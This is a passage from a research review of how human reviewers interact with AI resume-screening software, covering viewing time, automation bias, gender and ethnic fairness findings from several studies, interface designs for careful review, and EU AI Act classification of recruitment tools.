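Job portals may already have suitable records. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 66,654 jobs at Jobindex for which recruiters first saw a list of recommended candidates and could then search for others. Recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs per job, clicked on 24 and contacted 23. The median number contacted (21) was higher than the median number clicked on (16), so for at least some jobs recruiters must have contacted people whose CVs they had not clicked on. If the portal also logged times, researchers could compare how long recruiters spent on recommended candidates and on those they found by searching. They would still have to account for recruiters choosing when to search.

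## Does less viewing time lead to worse or less fair selection?

Less viewing time can make selection worse or less fair, but the evidence does not show that it usually does. Reading less makes selection worse only if, by reading more, the reviewer would have corrected more of the software's mistakes than they introduced themselves. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters who took longest were not detectably more accurate than those with better software. The field studies below tracked what happened to candidates but do not report reading times.

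### Which mistakes remain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 40 percent of the wrong recommendations but overturn 5 percent of the 900 correct ones. Quick reviewers catch 15 percent of the wrong ones and overturn 2 percent of the correct ones.

| | No review | Careful reviewers | Quick reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
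| Software's mistakes left uncorrected | 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 105 | 103 |

Careful reviewers correct 25 more of the software's mistakes than quick reviewers do, but they also make 27 more of their own, so their total is only two mistakes higher. An employer who accepted every recommendation would have done slightly better than either group.

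Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if reviewers overturn more wrong recommendations than correct ones. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. The careful reviewers are eight times as likely and the quick ones seven and a half times, so both add more mistakes than they remove. The required ratio is lower when the software is less accurate. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same careful reviewers would leave 160 mistakes and the quick ones 186, so both kinds of review would help, and careful review would help more. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with 85-percent-accurate software made more mistakes than the software would have made alone.

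Wrongly rejecting a strong applicant also matters more than wrongly advancing a weak one, because an interviewer can still turn down the weak applicant, but nobody is likely to look at the rejected one again. Two employers that each made about 100 mistakes could therefore have lost very different numbers of strong applicants.

The same arithmetic applies to fairness. Suppose that 80 of the software's 100 mistakes are rejections of good applicants over 50, and that reviewers catch these as often as any other mistake. Careful reviewers leave 48 of them and quick reviewers leave 68, so careful review is fairer to older applicants even though it produces two more mistakes overall. But the reviewers' own mistakes fall on somebody too. If reviewers mostly overturn correct recommendations when the applicant has a foreign name, the careful ones do this 45 times and the quick ones 18. (Disparities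 can also grow without any identifiable mistake, as they did when participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased ticks among equally qualified candidates.)

### Gender balance at Jobindex

The closest evidence on whether recruiters who deliberate more choose more fairly comes from Jobindex, the Danish job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 27 months of its logs, from April 2023 to July 2025, and the main analysis uses 58,765 jobs, each handled by a single recruiter. For each job, software listed 100 recommended candidates. Recruiters checked this list before searching by hand in 37,070 cases and began with their own searches in the other 21,695. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

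The researchers compared recruiters who skipped the list, recruiters who checked it, and the software alone. The software-only condition is hypothetical. It assumes that, for each job, Jobindex automatically contacted as many of the software's top candidates as the recruiter actually contacted.

Their fairness measure is the share of available women who reach a given stage divided by the share of available men who do. If recruiters contact 8 of every 10,000 women with a CV online and 10 of every 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Where candidates had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from first names.

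The software alone had the lowest ratio, 0.699. Recruiters who searched only by hand reached 0.813, and those who checked the recommendations first reached 0.854. The paper's text reports a statistically significant gap of 0.063 between these two groups of recruiters, but the averages in its table differ by 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches a different comparison, between searches recruiters made after checking the recommendations and searches they made without them. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.041 gap is significant.

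The paper bases its claim about deliberation on how the ratio changes between stages. A recruiter "views" the candidates who appear in her search results, "clicks" on some to open their CVs, and contacts those she considers suitable.

| Stage | Manual search only | Recommendations checked, all candidates | Candidates from the list | Candidates from later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
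| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |

In every column, the ratio is highest among the candidates whom recruiters contacted. The researchers reason that recruiters think most about the people they contact, less about people whose CVs they open, and least about people who only appear on the screen. They conclude that more deliberation produces fairer lists.

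These stages do not measure viewing time, though. A recruiter who contacts someone may have taken five seconds or five minutes to decide that she likes the application. She can also contact people without opening their CVs. A better test would compare the candidates she contacted after opening their CVs with those she contacted from the search results alone. The paper does not report that comparison, although it should be possible from the logs.

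Recruiters also chose when to check the list, often based on a job's difficulty and industry. The software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. No recruiter had changed those lists, so the difference of about 0.03 must come from the jobs themselves or from when they came up. That difference could account for most of the 0.041 advantage of recruiters who checked the list over those who did not, even if the recommendations had influenced nobody.

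Viewing time could be mixed up with the type of job in the same way. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods, and the researchers think this explains why the ratio varies so much from month to month. But busy months may also bring different vacancies. Even relative to the CVs in the same job category, the ratio was 0.49 in iron and metal work and 1.39 in executive management, so a change in the mix of jobs could move the monthly figure even if recruiters didn't change how they read. To test whether time itself matters, Jobindex would have to vary it at random across similar jobs.

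A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the list, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, so recruiters removed some of the imbalance. It is unclear how, because the search results hid names, photos and gender. The researchers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, perhaps subconsciously. To do so, they would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV.

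The highest ratio, 0.876, is for candidates whom recruiters found by hand after checking the list. The researchers think that seeing the recommendations improved these later searches. A more mundane explanation is that the list had too many men on it, so recruiters had already contacted suitable men and had fewer left to find.

The measure also compares the contacted candidates with everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so a ratio below 1 does not by itself show discrimination. Jobindex has data on how candidates replied, but not on whom employers eventually hired. Jobs with more balanced lists drew very slightly more positive replies (correlation 0.067).

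### Faster decisions and lower thresholds

An experiment outside hiring shows that decisions can change even when accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave word puzzles to 290 people in the UK. Each puzzle had 16 words, some misleading, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. Any AI help came from answers GPT-4 had generated in advance, which were right 70 percent of the time.

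The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The first had no AI, and the second got a plain yes-or-no recommendation. The third got a recommendation with an explanation, and the fourth got a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation, a design that Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

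Participants given the plain recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per decision, and the hypothesis-driven group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. The group with no AI fell between the two. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, even though the slowest group spent nearly 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the fastest.

They did find a difference in how much evidence participants wanted before saying yes. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates this threshold from sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell real themes from false ones. Let *H* be the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* the share of false themes that she accepts. *Z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Then:

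sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A threshold of 0 means that a person favors neither yes nor no, and a positive threshold means that they tend to say no. The statistical model in Benk and Miller has a baseline threshold of 1.16, which is very cautious. A plain AI recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI.

For illustration, a participant with a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 1.16 would accept about 25 percent of real themes and 5 percent of false ones. With a threshold of 0.97, she would accept about 32 percent of real themes and 7 percent of false ones. If half of the themes are real, her accuracy would rise from about 60 percent to 62 percent. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that difference, but her mistakes would have shifted from missing real themes towards accepting false ones.

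Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, and accuracy alone would not reveal it. The change is not necessarily for the worse, because participants started out so cautious that a lower threshold brought them closer to neutral. In hiring, the equivalent would be advancing more suitable applicants along with a few more unsuitable ones. An employer might welcome that if it has too few applicants, but might not if it has too many.

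Speed does not seem to explain the shift. The threshold fell most, by 0.34, in the group that received explanations with the recommendations, and that group was slower than the one that received recommendations alone. The hypothesis-driven group's threshold did not differ significantly from the no-AI group's. Seeing a recommendation therefore seems to have mattered more than deciding quickly.

In both screening and these puzzles, people make yes-or-no decisions with imperfect advice. But the participants were not recruiters, and puzzles, unlike most resumes, have a definite answer. Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no different, which is a weak reason to doubt that experience would protect recruiters. The direction of the shift may also differ in screening, because software that rejects most applicants could make reviewers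 less willing to say yes.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) makes the best-known case for following the software. It covers 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

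The test itself seems to have been useful. The firms introduced it at different locations at different times, and workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it. Longer stays mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one had applied and did not get a job. For each manager, they divided the number of exceptions by the maximum possible with the same applicants and vacancies. This exception rate averaged 22 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's rate was associated with a 6 to 7 percent shorter stay among the people hired. If managers had overruled the test because they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed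 longer.

About a quarter of the hires had records of output per hour, such as calls handled or forms entered. Among these hires, managers who made more exceptions did not get noticeably higher output, so there is little sign that they gave up some loyalty to get better workers.

The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. A manager whose green applicants all turned him down would look as though he had overruled the test, and an unpleasant workplace might have both more refusals and more resignations. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location. They found the same pattern when they used only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies.

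They also compared applicants whom a manager hired from the same group at different times. Green applicants who were first passed over for yellow ones and hired in a later month stayed about 4 percent longer than those yellow hires, though this estimate is imprecise. The evidence was stronger when the manager had first hired a red applicant. The greens he had passed over stayed about 14 percent longer than the red hire, and the yellows about 12 percent longer.

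Many of these exceptions were therefore probably mistakes. But the researchers did not randomly assign managers to overrule the test more or less often, and some individual exceptions may have been good. They also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs. This test also gave managers new information, whereas a resume-screening tool often processes the same document that the reviewer could read.

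The study also provides no direct evidence about viewing time. A manager can overrule a rating in seconds on a hunch, or after an hour-long interview. The results support shorter viewing only if managers who read less also overrule the test less often, and only if the test is better than their judgement.

### What a resume does not contain

Spending longer on a resume cannot help if the relevant information isn't in it. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; previously titled *Better Together*) tested an AI system that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which developed the system.

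In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between two sets of recruiters. Both sets saw each applicant's resume and a keyword-based score of how well it matched the job, but only one set also saw the interview report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which set of recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, based on 140 finalists, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 34 points.

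The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to the company's usual process or to one that began with the AI interview. Each process produced 35 finalists. Nineteen from the AI process passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the usual one. This difference of 20 percentage points could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43.

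These results are often a poor guide to what happens when reviewers follow a resume recommendation, because the resume score already gave both groups of recruiters in the first experiment such a recommendation. Recruiters who saw the report chose candidates with lower resume scores but stronger skills in the AI interview. They did better partly because they departed from the resume algorithm's ranking when another algorithm gave them better information.

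The report was probably useful because resumes were unreliable. About 21 percent of the applicants who completed the AI interview in the second experiment listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency, and a recruiter could read one of these resumes for ten minutes without discovering the problem. An outside expert who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency.

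The recruiters may also have saved time. Aka and colleagues estimate that screening for the second job would take about 82 hours with the AI interview instead of 160, but they based this on a standard model of recruiters' work, not on logged viewing times. Applicants spent around 4,170 hours in AI interviews, far more than the estimated saving. Three-quarters of those invited did not complete one, and women were slightly more likely than men to drop out.

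A pass in the final interview also reflects only a hiring manager's opinion. The researchers do not know how well anyone did the job afterwards. They expect smaller gains for senior roles, where resumes contain more useful information.

### A proportionate list and unequal interviews

*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compared traditional hiring at one of Sweden's largest food retailers with hiring in which an algorithm assessed applicants first. The company had hoped to increase diversity, but algorithmic hiring reduced it. The researchers attribute this mainly to how the managers and the algorithm interacted, and less to bias in the algorithm. The study would strengthen the case against following the software if it showed that selection became less fair because managers followed it.

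According to an interview with Bursell in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, the disparity arose when managers chose whom to invite. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about the job's requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. The algorithm used the results to give managers a list of qualified candidates. People with non-European-sounding names appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers, and their test results were no worse than other applicants'. Managers then rejected a disproportionate number of these candidates, but invited women in proportion to their share of the list.

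Applicants with non-European-sounding names would have done better if the managers had followed the list more closely, so this is poor evidence of over-reliance. It is closer to the invented example of reviewers who overturn correct recommendations for people with foreign names. But it does not settle the argument in favour of the software, because managers made more diverse selections when they ran the whole process themselves than when they chose from the list.

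The study did not identify the reason. Bursell suggests that managers may have had their own ways of creating diversity in the traditional process, even if these were not strictly meritocratic. They might have lost that opportunity once the algorithm decided whom they saw. Nothing in the published figures suggests that faster reading led managers to discard people.

A balanced shortlist can also lead to unbalanced hiring when managers have no gender bias. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied this using nearly 800,000 job applications and found that the final hires were less diverse when the algorithm's criteria were more similar to the hiring manager's.

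Suppose 80 men and 20 women of equal average ability apply for a job, and the algorithm shortlists the best five of each. The best five of 80 will usually score higher than the best five of 20. A manager who values the same qualities as the algorithm will therefore choose mostly men, while one who looks for unrelated qualities will choose men and women about equally often. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who relies heavily on the algorithm's scores could make the final selection less balanced than the shortlist.

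### What each study measured

These studies can seem to contradict one another because they use different standards of good selection.

| Study | Type of outcome | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Job performance | How long workers stayed, and output per hour for some of them |
| Aka and colleagues | Interview success | Whether finalists passed an interview with a hiring manager |
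| *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* | Group disparity | Rates at which recruiters viewed, opened and contacted women and men |
| Bursell and Roumbanis | Group disparity | Diversity under traditional and algorithmic hiring |
| Benk and Miller | None of these | Accuracy, thresholds and decision time in word puzzles |

Even the job performance measures are incomplete. Output per hour is a reasonable measure of data entry but a poor one of a payroll manager's work, and length of stay can mislead because someone may stay in a job for lack of a better offer. A process can also do well by one standard and badly by another. Hoffman and colleagues' analysis does not show whether managers who followed the test hired a less diverse workforce, and Jobindex cannot tell whether the women its recruiters contacted got the jobs.

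## What makes reviewers examine candidates more carefully?

Warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes can lead them to open more pages, but in the hiring experiment that tested such a warning, the warned reviewers did not choose better applicants. Reminding reviewers of their responsibility had no detectable effect on how they searched or whom they chose. Having reviewers judge each applicant before they see the recommendation is more promising, but the strongest evidence for this comes from outside hiring. Reviewers who read everything first also save little or no time.

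### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both messages on 93 people. This is almost certainly the dashboard experiment that Malin and colleagues reanalysed a year later, because the jobs, dashboard, sample size and most of the researchers match. The earlier paper reports the viewing times, which the later one leaves out.

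The researchers recruited 100 people through a student mailing list, flyers and social media. They removed three who had technical problems and four who finished both tasks unusually fast. Those four may have accepted the ranking without checking it, so removing them may have made automation bias look rarer than it was. The remaining participants were 23 years old on average, and ten had some experience in HR.

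One group read only the basic description. The error-warning group also read how the software extracted and scored information, that similar systems had made errors in earlier studies, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The responsibility group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment.

Participants took in both messages. Compared with the basic group, the error-warning group agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because it might be wrong (4.0 vs. 3.0 on a five-point scale), and the responsibility group agreed more strongly that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.5 vs. 2.6).

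Kupfer and colleagues measured thoroughness by time, clicks and pages opened, and they interpret low values as automation bias. These measures are only a proxy for bias, because a participant who spots a missing qualification in five seconds counts as more biased than one who rereads the page for a minute. The experiment also didn't measure reliance directly, since it had no group without a ranking, and the paper reports only how many suitable applicants participants chose, not how often they accepted the software's planted mistakes.

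The table shows the main results. The overviews and detail pages together made up the dashboard's second level. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that read only the basic description.

| Task and measure | Basic description | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: seconds on overviews | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| First task: seconds on detail pages | 48 | 74 | 55 |
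| First task: seconds on chatbot conversations | 27 | 36 | 24 |
| First task: detail pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| First task: suitable applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Second task: seconds on overviews | 285 | 244 | 269 |
| Second task: seconds on detail pages | 44 | 61 | 48 |
| Second task: seconds on chatbot conversations | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Second task: detail pages opened | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
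| Second task: suitable applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning seems to have shifted participants' attention more than it increased their total viewing time. In the second task, warned participants spent 17 seconds longer than the basic group on the chatbot conversations but about 40 seconds less on the overviews. They spent 337 seconds on all pages beyond the opening screen, compared with 344 for the basic group. In the first task they apparently spent far less time overall, but the figure of 121 seconds may be a misprint. A gap that large would normally be statistically significant in groups of this size, but the paper reports no significant difference in time for that task.

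Participants may also have redirected their attention to the wrong material. They could find the planted mistakes only in the overviews and detail pages, so spending longer on the chatbot conversations would not have exposed them. People who spent more time on the overviews tended to choose more suitable applicants (correlations of 0.39 and 0.35 in the two tasks), while time spent on the conversations did not correlate significantly with good selection. These are only correlations, and careful people may both spend longer on the overviews and select better. Still, telling reviewers to check each essential requirement would probably be more useful than telling them to check everything.

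Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment had the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the group averages differed by more than half an applicant. It therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from the warning.

Warned participants rated their own decisions higher (4.3 out of 5) than the basic group did (3.7). Two of the four questions behind this rating were about whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard, so the rating partly reflects effort. An employer who asked participants how well they had chosen would still have overestimated the warning's benefit.

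The responsibility message may have failed because people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when responsible for its outcome. In earlier flight simulations, making participants responsible for their accuracy or overall performance did reduce automation bias. A null result from 60 people, most of them students with nothing at stake, is weak evidence that accountability is useless at work.

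Seeing the software make mistakes may have a stronger effect than a written warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite process-control studies in which people who had encountered errors during training later relied less on the system. In Dell'Acqua's study, the recruiters with the less accurate software had also seen it make mistakes, and they spent longer on each application.

### One score or several

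Kupfer and colleagues showed half of their participants a single matching score for each applicant on the opening screen, and showed the other half separate ratings of education, abilities and personality. They expected a single score to encourage people to accept the ranking without looking further.

Participants with the single score spent less time on the opening screen than those with separate ratings (106 seconds compared with 181 in the first task, and 63 compared with 106 in the second). But they did not spend significantly less time on the other pages, open fewer of them or choose fewer suitable applicants. The separate ratings therefore added about four to seven seconds per applicant with no measurable benefit.

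In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless recommend presenting data in less aggregated form to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. They reason that participants moved on from the single score quickly because it gave them too little information, but acknowledge that it may simply have taken less time to read. Employers may have other reasons to prefer several ratings, but this experiment does not show that using them makes reviewers more careful.

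### An implicit association test before screening

Wilson and colleagues tried giving half of the participants an implicit association test before they screened resumes. The test took about five minutes and measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. In one round, a participant might press one key for White faces and high-status words such as "capable", and another for Black faces and low-status words such as "incapable". Another round reverses the pairings. If she sorts faster in the first round, the test indicates that she associates White people more strongly with high status. The comparison with Hispanic people used surnames instead of faces.

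Participants who screened candidates before taking the test favoured White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. This difference was smaller or reversed among those who took the test first. The order of the tasks probably affected the difference, since its interaction with job status was statistically significant (p = 0.006). But no comparison between specific groups was significant, so it is unclear which candidates the test helped.

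The 13 percent figure comes from these uncertain comparisons. For high-status jobs, participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the main change was in low-status jobs, where participants became 12.6 percentage points less likely to favour them. Wilson and colleagues count both changes as movement away from stereotypes, because they treat a preference for non-White candidates in low-status jobs as stereotypical. However, the second change could disadvantage Asian applicants for jobs such as usher.

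HR Dive reported, citing the university, that bias dropped 13 percent among participants who began with the test. That overstates the result, because the estimate was uncertain and applied only to some candidates. The report could also lead employers to think that the test made people resist biased software. If it had, the effect should have varied with the recommendations participants saw, but the researchers found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.62). The estimates also include trials without any software.

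Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways of reminding people about stereotypes might also work. Participants who had just sorted faces by race and status may have guessed that the study was about race, although the instructions presented the test as a measure of speed and accuracy. The researchers do not report whether participants who took the test first spent longer on the resumes.

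### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who records her own decision before seeing the software's answer has to examine the application without help, and she can then compare her decision with the software's. In screening for a payroll job, for example, she would mark the applicant as suitable or unsuitable before the screen showed the software's tick or cross.

In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) tested how the timing of a ranking affects personnel selection. They randomly assigned 122 participants to see a ranking before reading about the applicants, afterwards, or not at all. Each participant completed five rounds. Those who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select people grew faster. However, the participants who were warned in Kupfer and colleagues' study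 also felt better about their choices without choosing better. Langer and colleagues expected people who saw the ranking first to decide fastest, since reviewers who see it afterwards still have to read the applications.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study outside hiring, includes an analysis of 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants with the lowest confidence in their first answer switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those with the highest confidence. The analysis covers only 27 people, and the researchers decided on it after collecting the data. All 27 answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the analysis can't show whether answering first reduces reliance.

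Confidence may help reviewers resist bad advice, but it may also lead them to reject good advice. The relationship between confidence and rejecting advice remained after the analysis adjusted for whether the AI and the participant were right, so there is no reason to think that confident people rejected only bad advice. A recruiter who has committed to a wrong decision may defend it against a correct recommendation. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode about 15 percent of perfect recommendations even without recording a decision first.

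An employer can avoid this problem by never showing the reviewer the recommendation. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the human and the AI judge each case independently, and a fixed procedure combines their judgements. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, including in a further comparison, covering more than 50,000 human choices, where the advice came with explanations. The exception was when people did no better than a coin flip.

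For example, an employer could accept a decision whenever the recruiter and the software agree, and otherwise ask a second recruiter who has seen neither answer. In Dell'Acqua's study, unaided recruiters were right about 72 percent of the time and the good software about 85 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right in about 61 percent of cases and they would disagree in about 35 percent. The second recruiter would settle 72 percent of the disagreements correctly, which adds 25 percentage points and brings the total to about 86 percent. Recruiters who saw the same software's recommendations were right only 74 percent of the time.

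The gain depends on recruiters being reasonably good. If they were right only half the time, the same procedure would be right about 68 percent of the time, much worse than the software alone. The mistakes of recruiters and software are also probably related, since both use the same resume, so 86 percent is probably too optimistic. Even with reasonably good recruiters and unrelated mistakes, the procedure would be only slightly more accurate than the software, and a thousand applications would need about 1,350 readings.

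### Evidence without a verdict

Software can also point out relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. For the payroll job, it might show that an applicant has ten years of experience but does not mention a required certificate, without adding a tick or cross. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups such designs with others that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, and separates them from designs that help people understand how reliable the AI is.

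In the most direct recent test, Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept a threshold close to that of people with no AI. They took 20 seconds longer per decision than people who got a plain recommendation, which would add about five and a half hours over a thousand decisions.

Removing the recommendation seems to have mattered more than adding ways to question it. Another group saw a recommendation and had tools for exploring alternative interpretations. Its threshold was 0.21 lower than that of the group without AI, close to the 0.19 drop in the group that saw only a recommendation. Employers who add an "explore the evidence" button beside a prominent score may therefore see little change in how reviewers decide.

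The experiment also provides tentative evidence about learning. Between the practice puzzles and the test, participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further, while those who saw only the evidence did not. All the groups got better at telling real themes from false ones, and the evidence-only group improved most. However, its estimated threshold was 0.09 below that of the group without AI, with a standard error of 0.06. It is not clearly different from the threshold of either that group or the group that got a plain recommendation.

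Another approach is to show people several possible answers instead of one. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw the AI's two most likely answers. On the low-confidence questions, this raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper interprets the difference as over-reliance. But on the questions the AI got wrong, participants did no worse on average than unaided people.

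In the same experiment, participants who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this difference between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. A screening system could similarly ask a reviewer whether the resume shows a payroll qualification and how recent the experience is, before anyone combines the answers. Answering these questions would probably take longer than giving a single yes or no, but a recruiter would find it hard to answer them without looking at the resume.

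### Explaining the recommendation

Explanations appeal to employers because reviewers still get the recommendation and may still save time. But an explanation can persuade a reviewer as easily as it can help her check the recommendation, which may be why thresholds fell most among the participants in Benk and Miller's study who received one.

Recent tests in other fields found small benefits or none. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's income or whether offenders would commit another crime. Written analysis from a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, how often they followed wrong advice or how often they rejected correct advice. Showing the pieces of analysis one after another instead of all at once made no difference.

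*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found modest improvements in decisions about tutoring, especially when participants saw both written reasons and highlighted text. But participants took longer with AI, and in most conditions they were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80 percent of the time. Novices mostly followed it, which worked well because it was usually right, while experts relied on it too little. For an employer with similarly accurate software, these explanations would have slowed reviewers without ensuring that they accepted good advice.

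*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports that showing the AI's reasoning step by step helped in difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading. It also suggests that people who receive no feedback on their performance may come to rely more on misleading advice. Recruiters often lack this feedback, since they rarely learn what happened to the applicants they rejected.

These results may be mixed because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on AI when verifying its recommendation took less mental effort than solving the problem themselves. If the software rejects an applicant because she "lacks a payroll certificate" and links to the qualifications section of her resume, a recruiter can check within seconds. If it rejects her because she "shows limited leadership potential",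 the recruiter has to read the whole resume and may still not know whether the software is right.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends comparing reviewers who work alone, reviewers who see a prediction without reasons, and reviewers who see reasons linked to evidence. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants or kinds of job, because an overall accuracy figure could hide those differences.

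### Minimum viewing times

The simplest way to raise viewing time is to prevent reviewers from moving on too soon, for example with a 30-second timer on each application. But a timer doesn't ensure that they read the application. They may look only at the recommendation, or answer an email until the timer runs out.

Wilson and colleagues required the people who rated the study's resumes in advance to spend at least 30 seconds on each. After every fourth resume, they also asked which occupation the participant had just been considering, and they excluded two of the 42 people for wrong answers. Participants took an average of 16 minutes to rate 16 resumes and answer the other questions, or up to a minute per resume, so many of them probably never had to wait for the timer.

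Every reviewer had the same minimum viewing time as a precaution, so the study could not test its effect. To do that, a researcher would have to randomly assign reviewers to screens with or without a timer, include some wrong recommendations, and count how many of these each group corrected. The researcher should also count how many correct recommendations each group overturned, because reviewers with time to fill may start to doubt good advice.

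The extra time is easier to estimate. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took about 20 seconds per application without AI, or a little over five and a half hours per thousand. A 30-second minimum would raise this to at least eight hours and 20 minutes. Reviewers would spend some of the extra time on applicants who plainly lack a required licence, when closer decisions might be a better use of it.

Asking reviewers a question about the resume, such as which payroll system the applicant has used, gives better evidence that they have read at least part of it than requiring a minimum viewing time. But reviewers can get into the habit of searching for the answer and ignoring everything else. A minimum time also makes viewing time less useful as a measurement, because if every application stays open for 30 seconds, the log won't show whether a reviewer was reading or waiting.

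## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

None of the laws covered here sets a minimum viewing time or a maximum rate of agreement with the software. Data protection law in the EU and the UK, and California's privacy rules, impose extra duties for automated decisions, which an employer avoids only if the reviewer has real influence on the outcome. The EU's AI Act and US discrimination law apply whether or not a person reviews the software's output. A recruiter who spends eight seconds on each candidate and accepts 98 percent of recommendations would probably fail California's test and could well fail the European ones, though her speed alone would not be decisive under any of these laws.

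### Why the AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk

The AI Act classifies the use of AI to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates as high-risk, which means it is allowed but must meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two reasons for this. Recruitment is the main way into the labour market, so a decision at this stage can shape someone's career and income. Employers also have more power and information than applicants do.

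Adding a reviewer does not take a tool off the list. Under the draft guidelines, the classification depends on what the provider (the company that develops the tool) intends it to do, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. The Act exempts some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but a tool that makes a specific recommendation about a case is not merely preparatory. The exemptions also never apply to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will perform at work. Most software that scores resumes seems to do this.

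The European Commission gives examples of exempt and high-risk hiring tools. A program that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt. A program that ranks applicants is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. A background-check tool whose output heavily influences who advances is also high-risk, even though "human review is formally part of the process".

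The European Commission invited comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July 2026. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines will not be binding even once adopted, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

### What Articles 14 and 26 add

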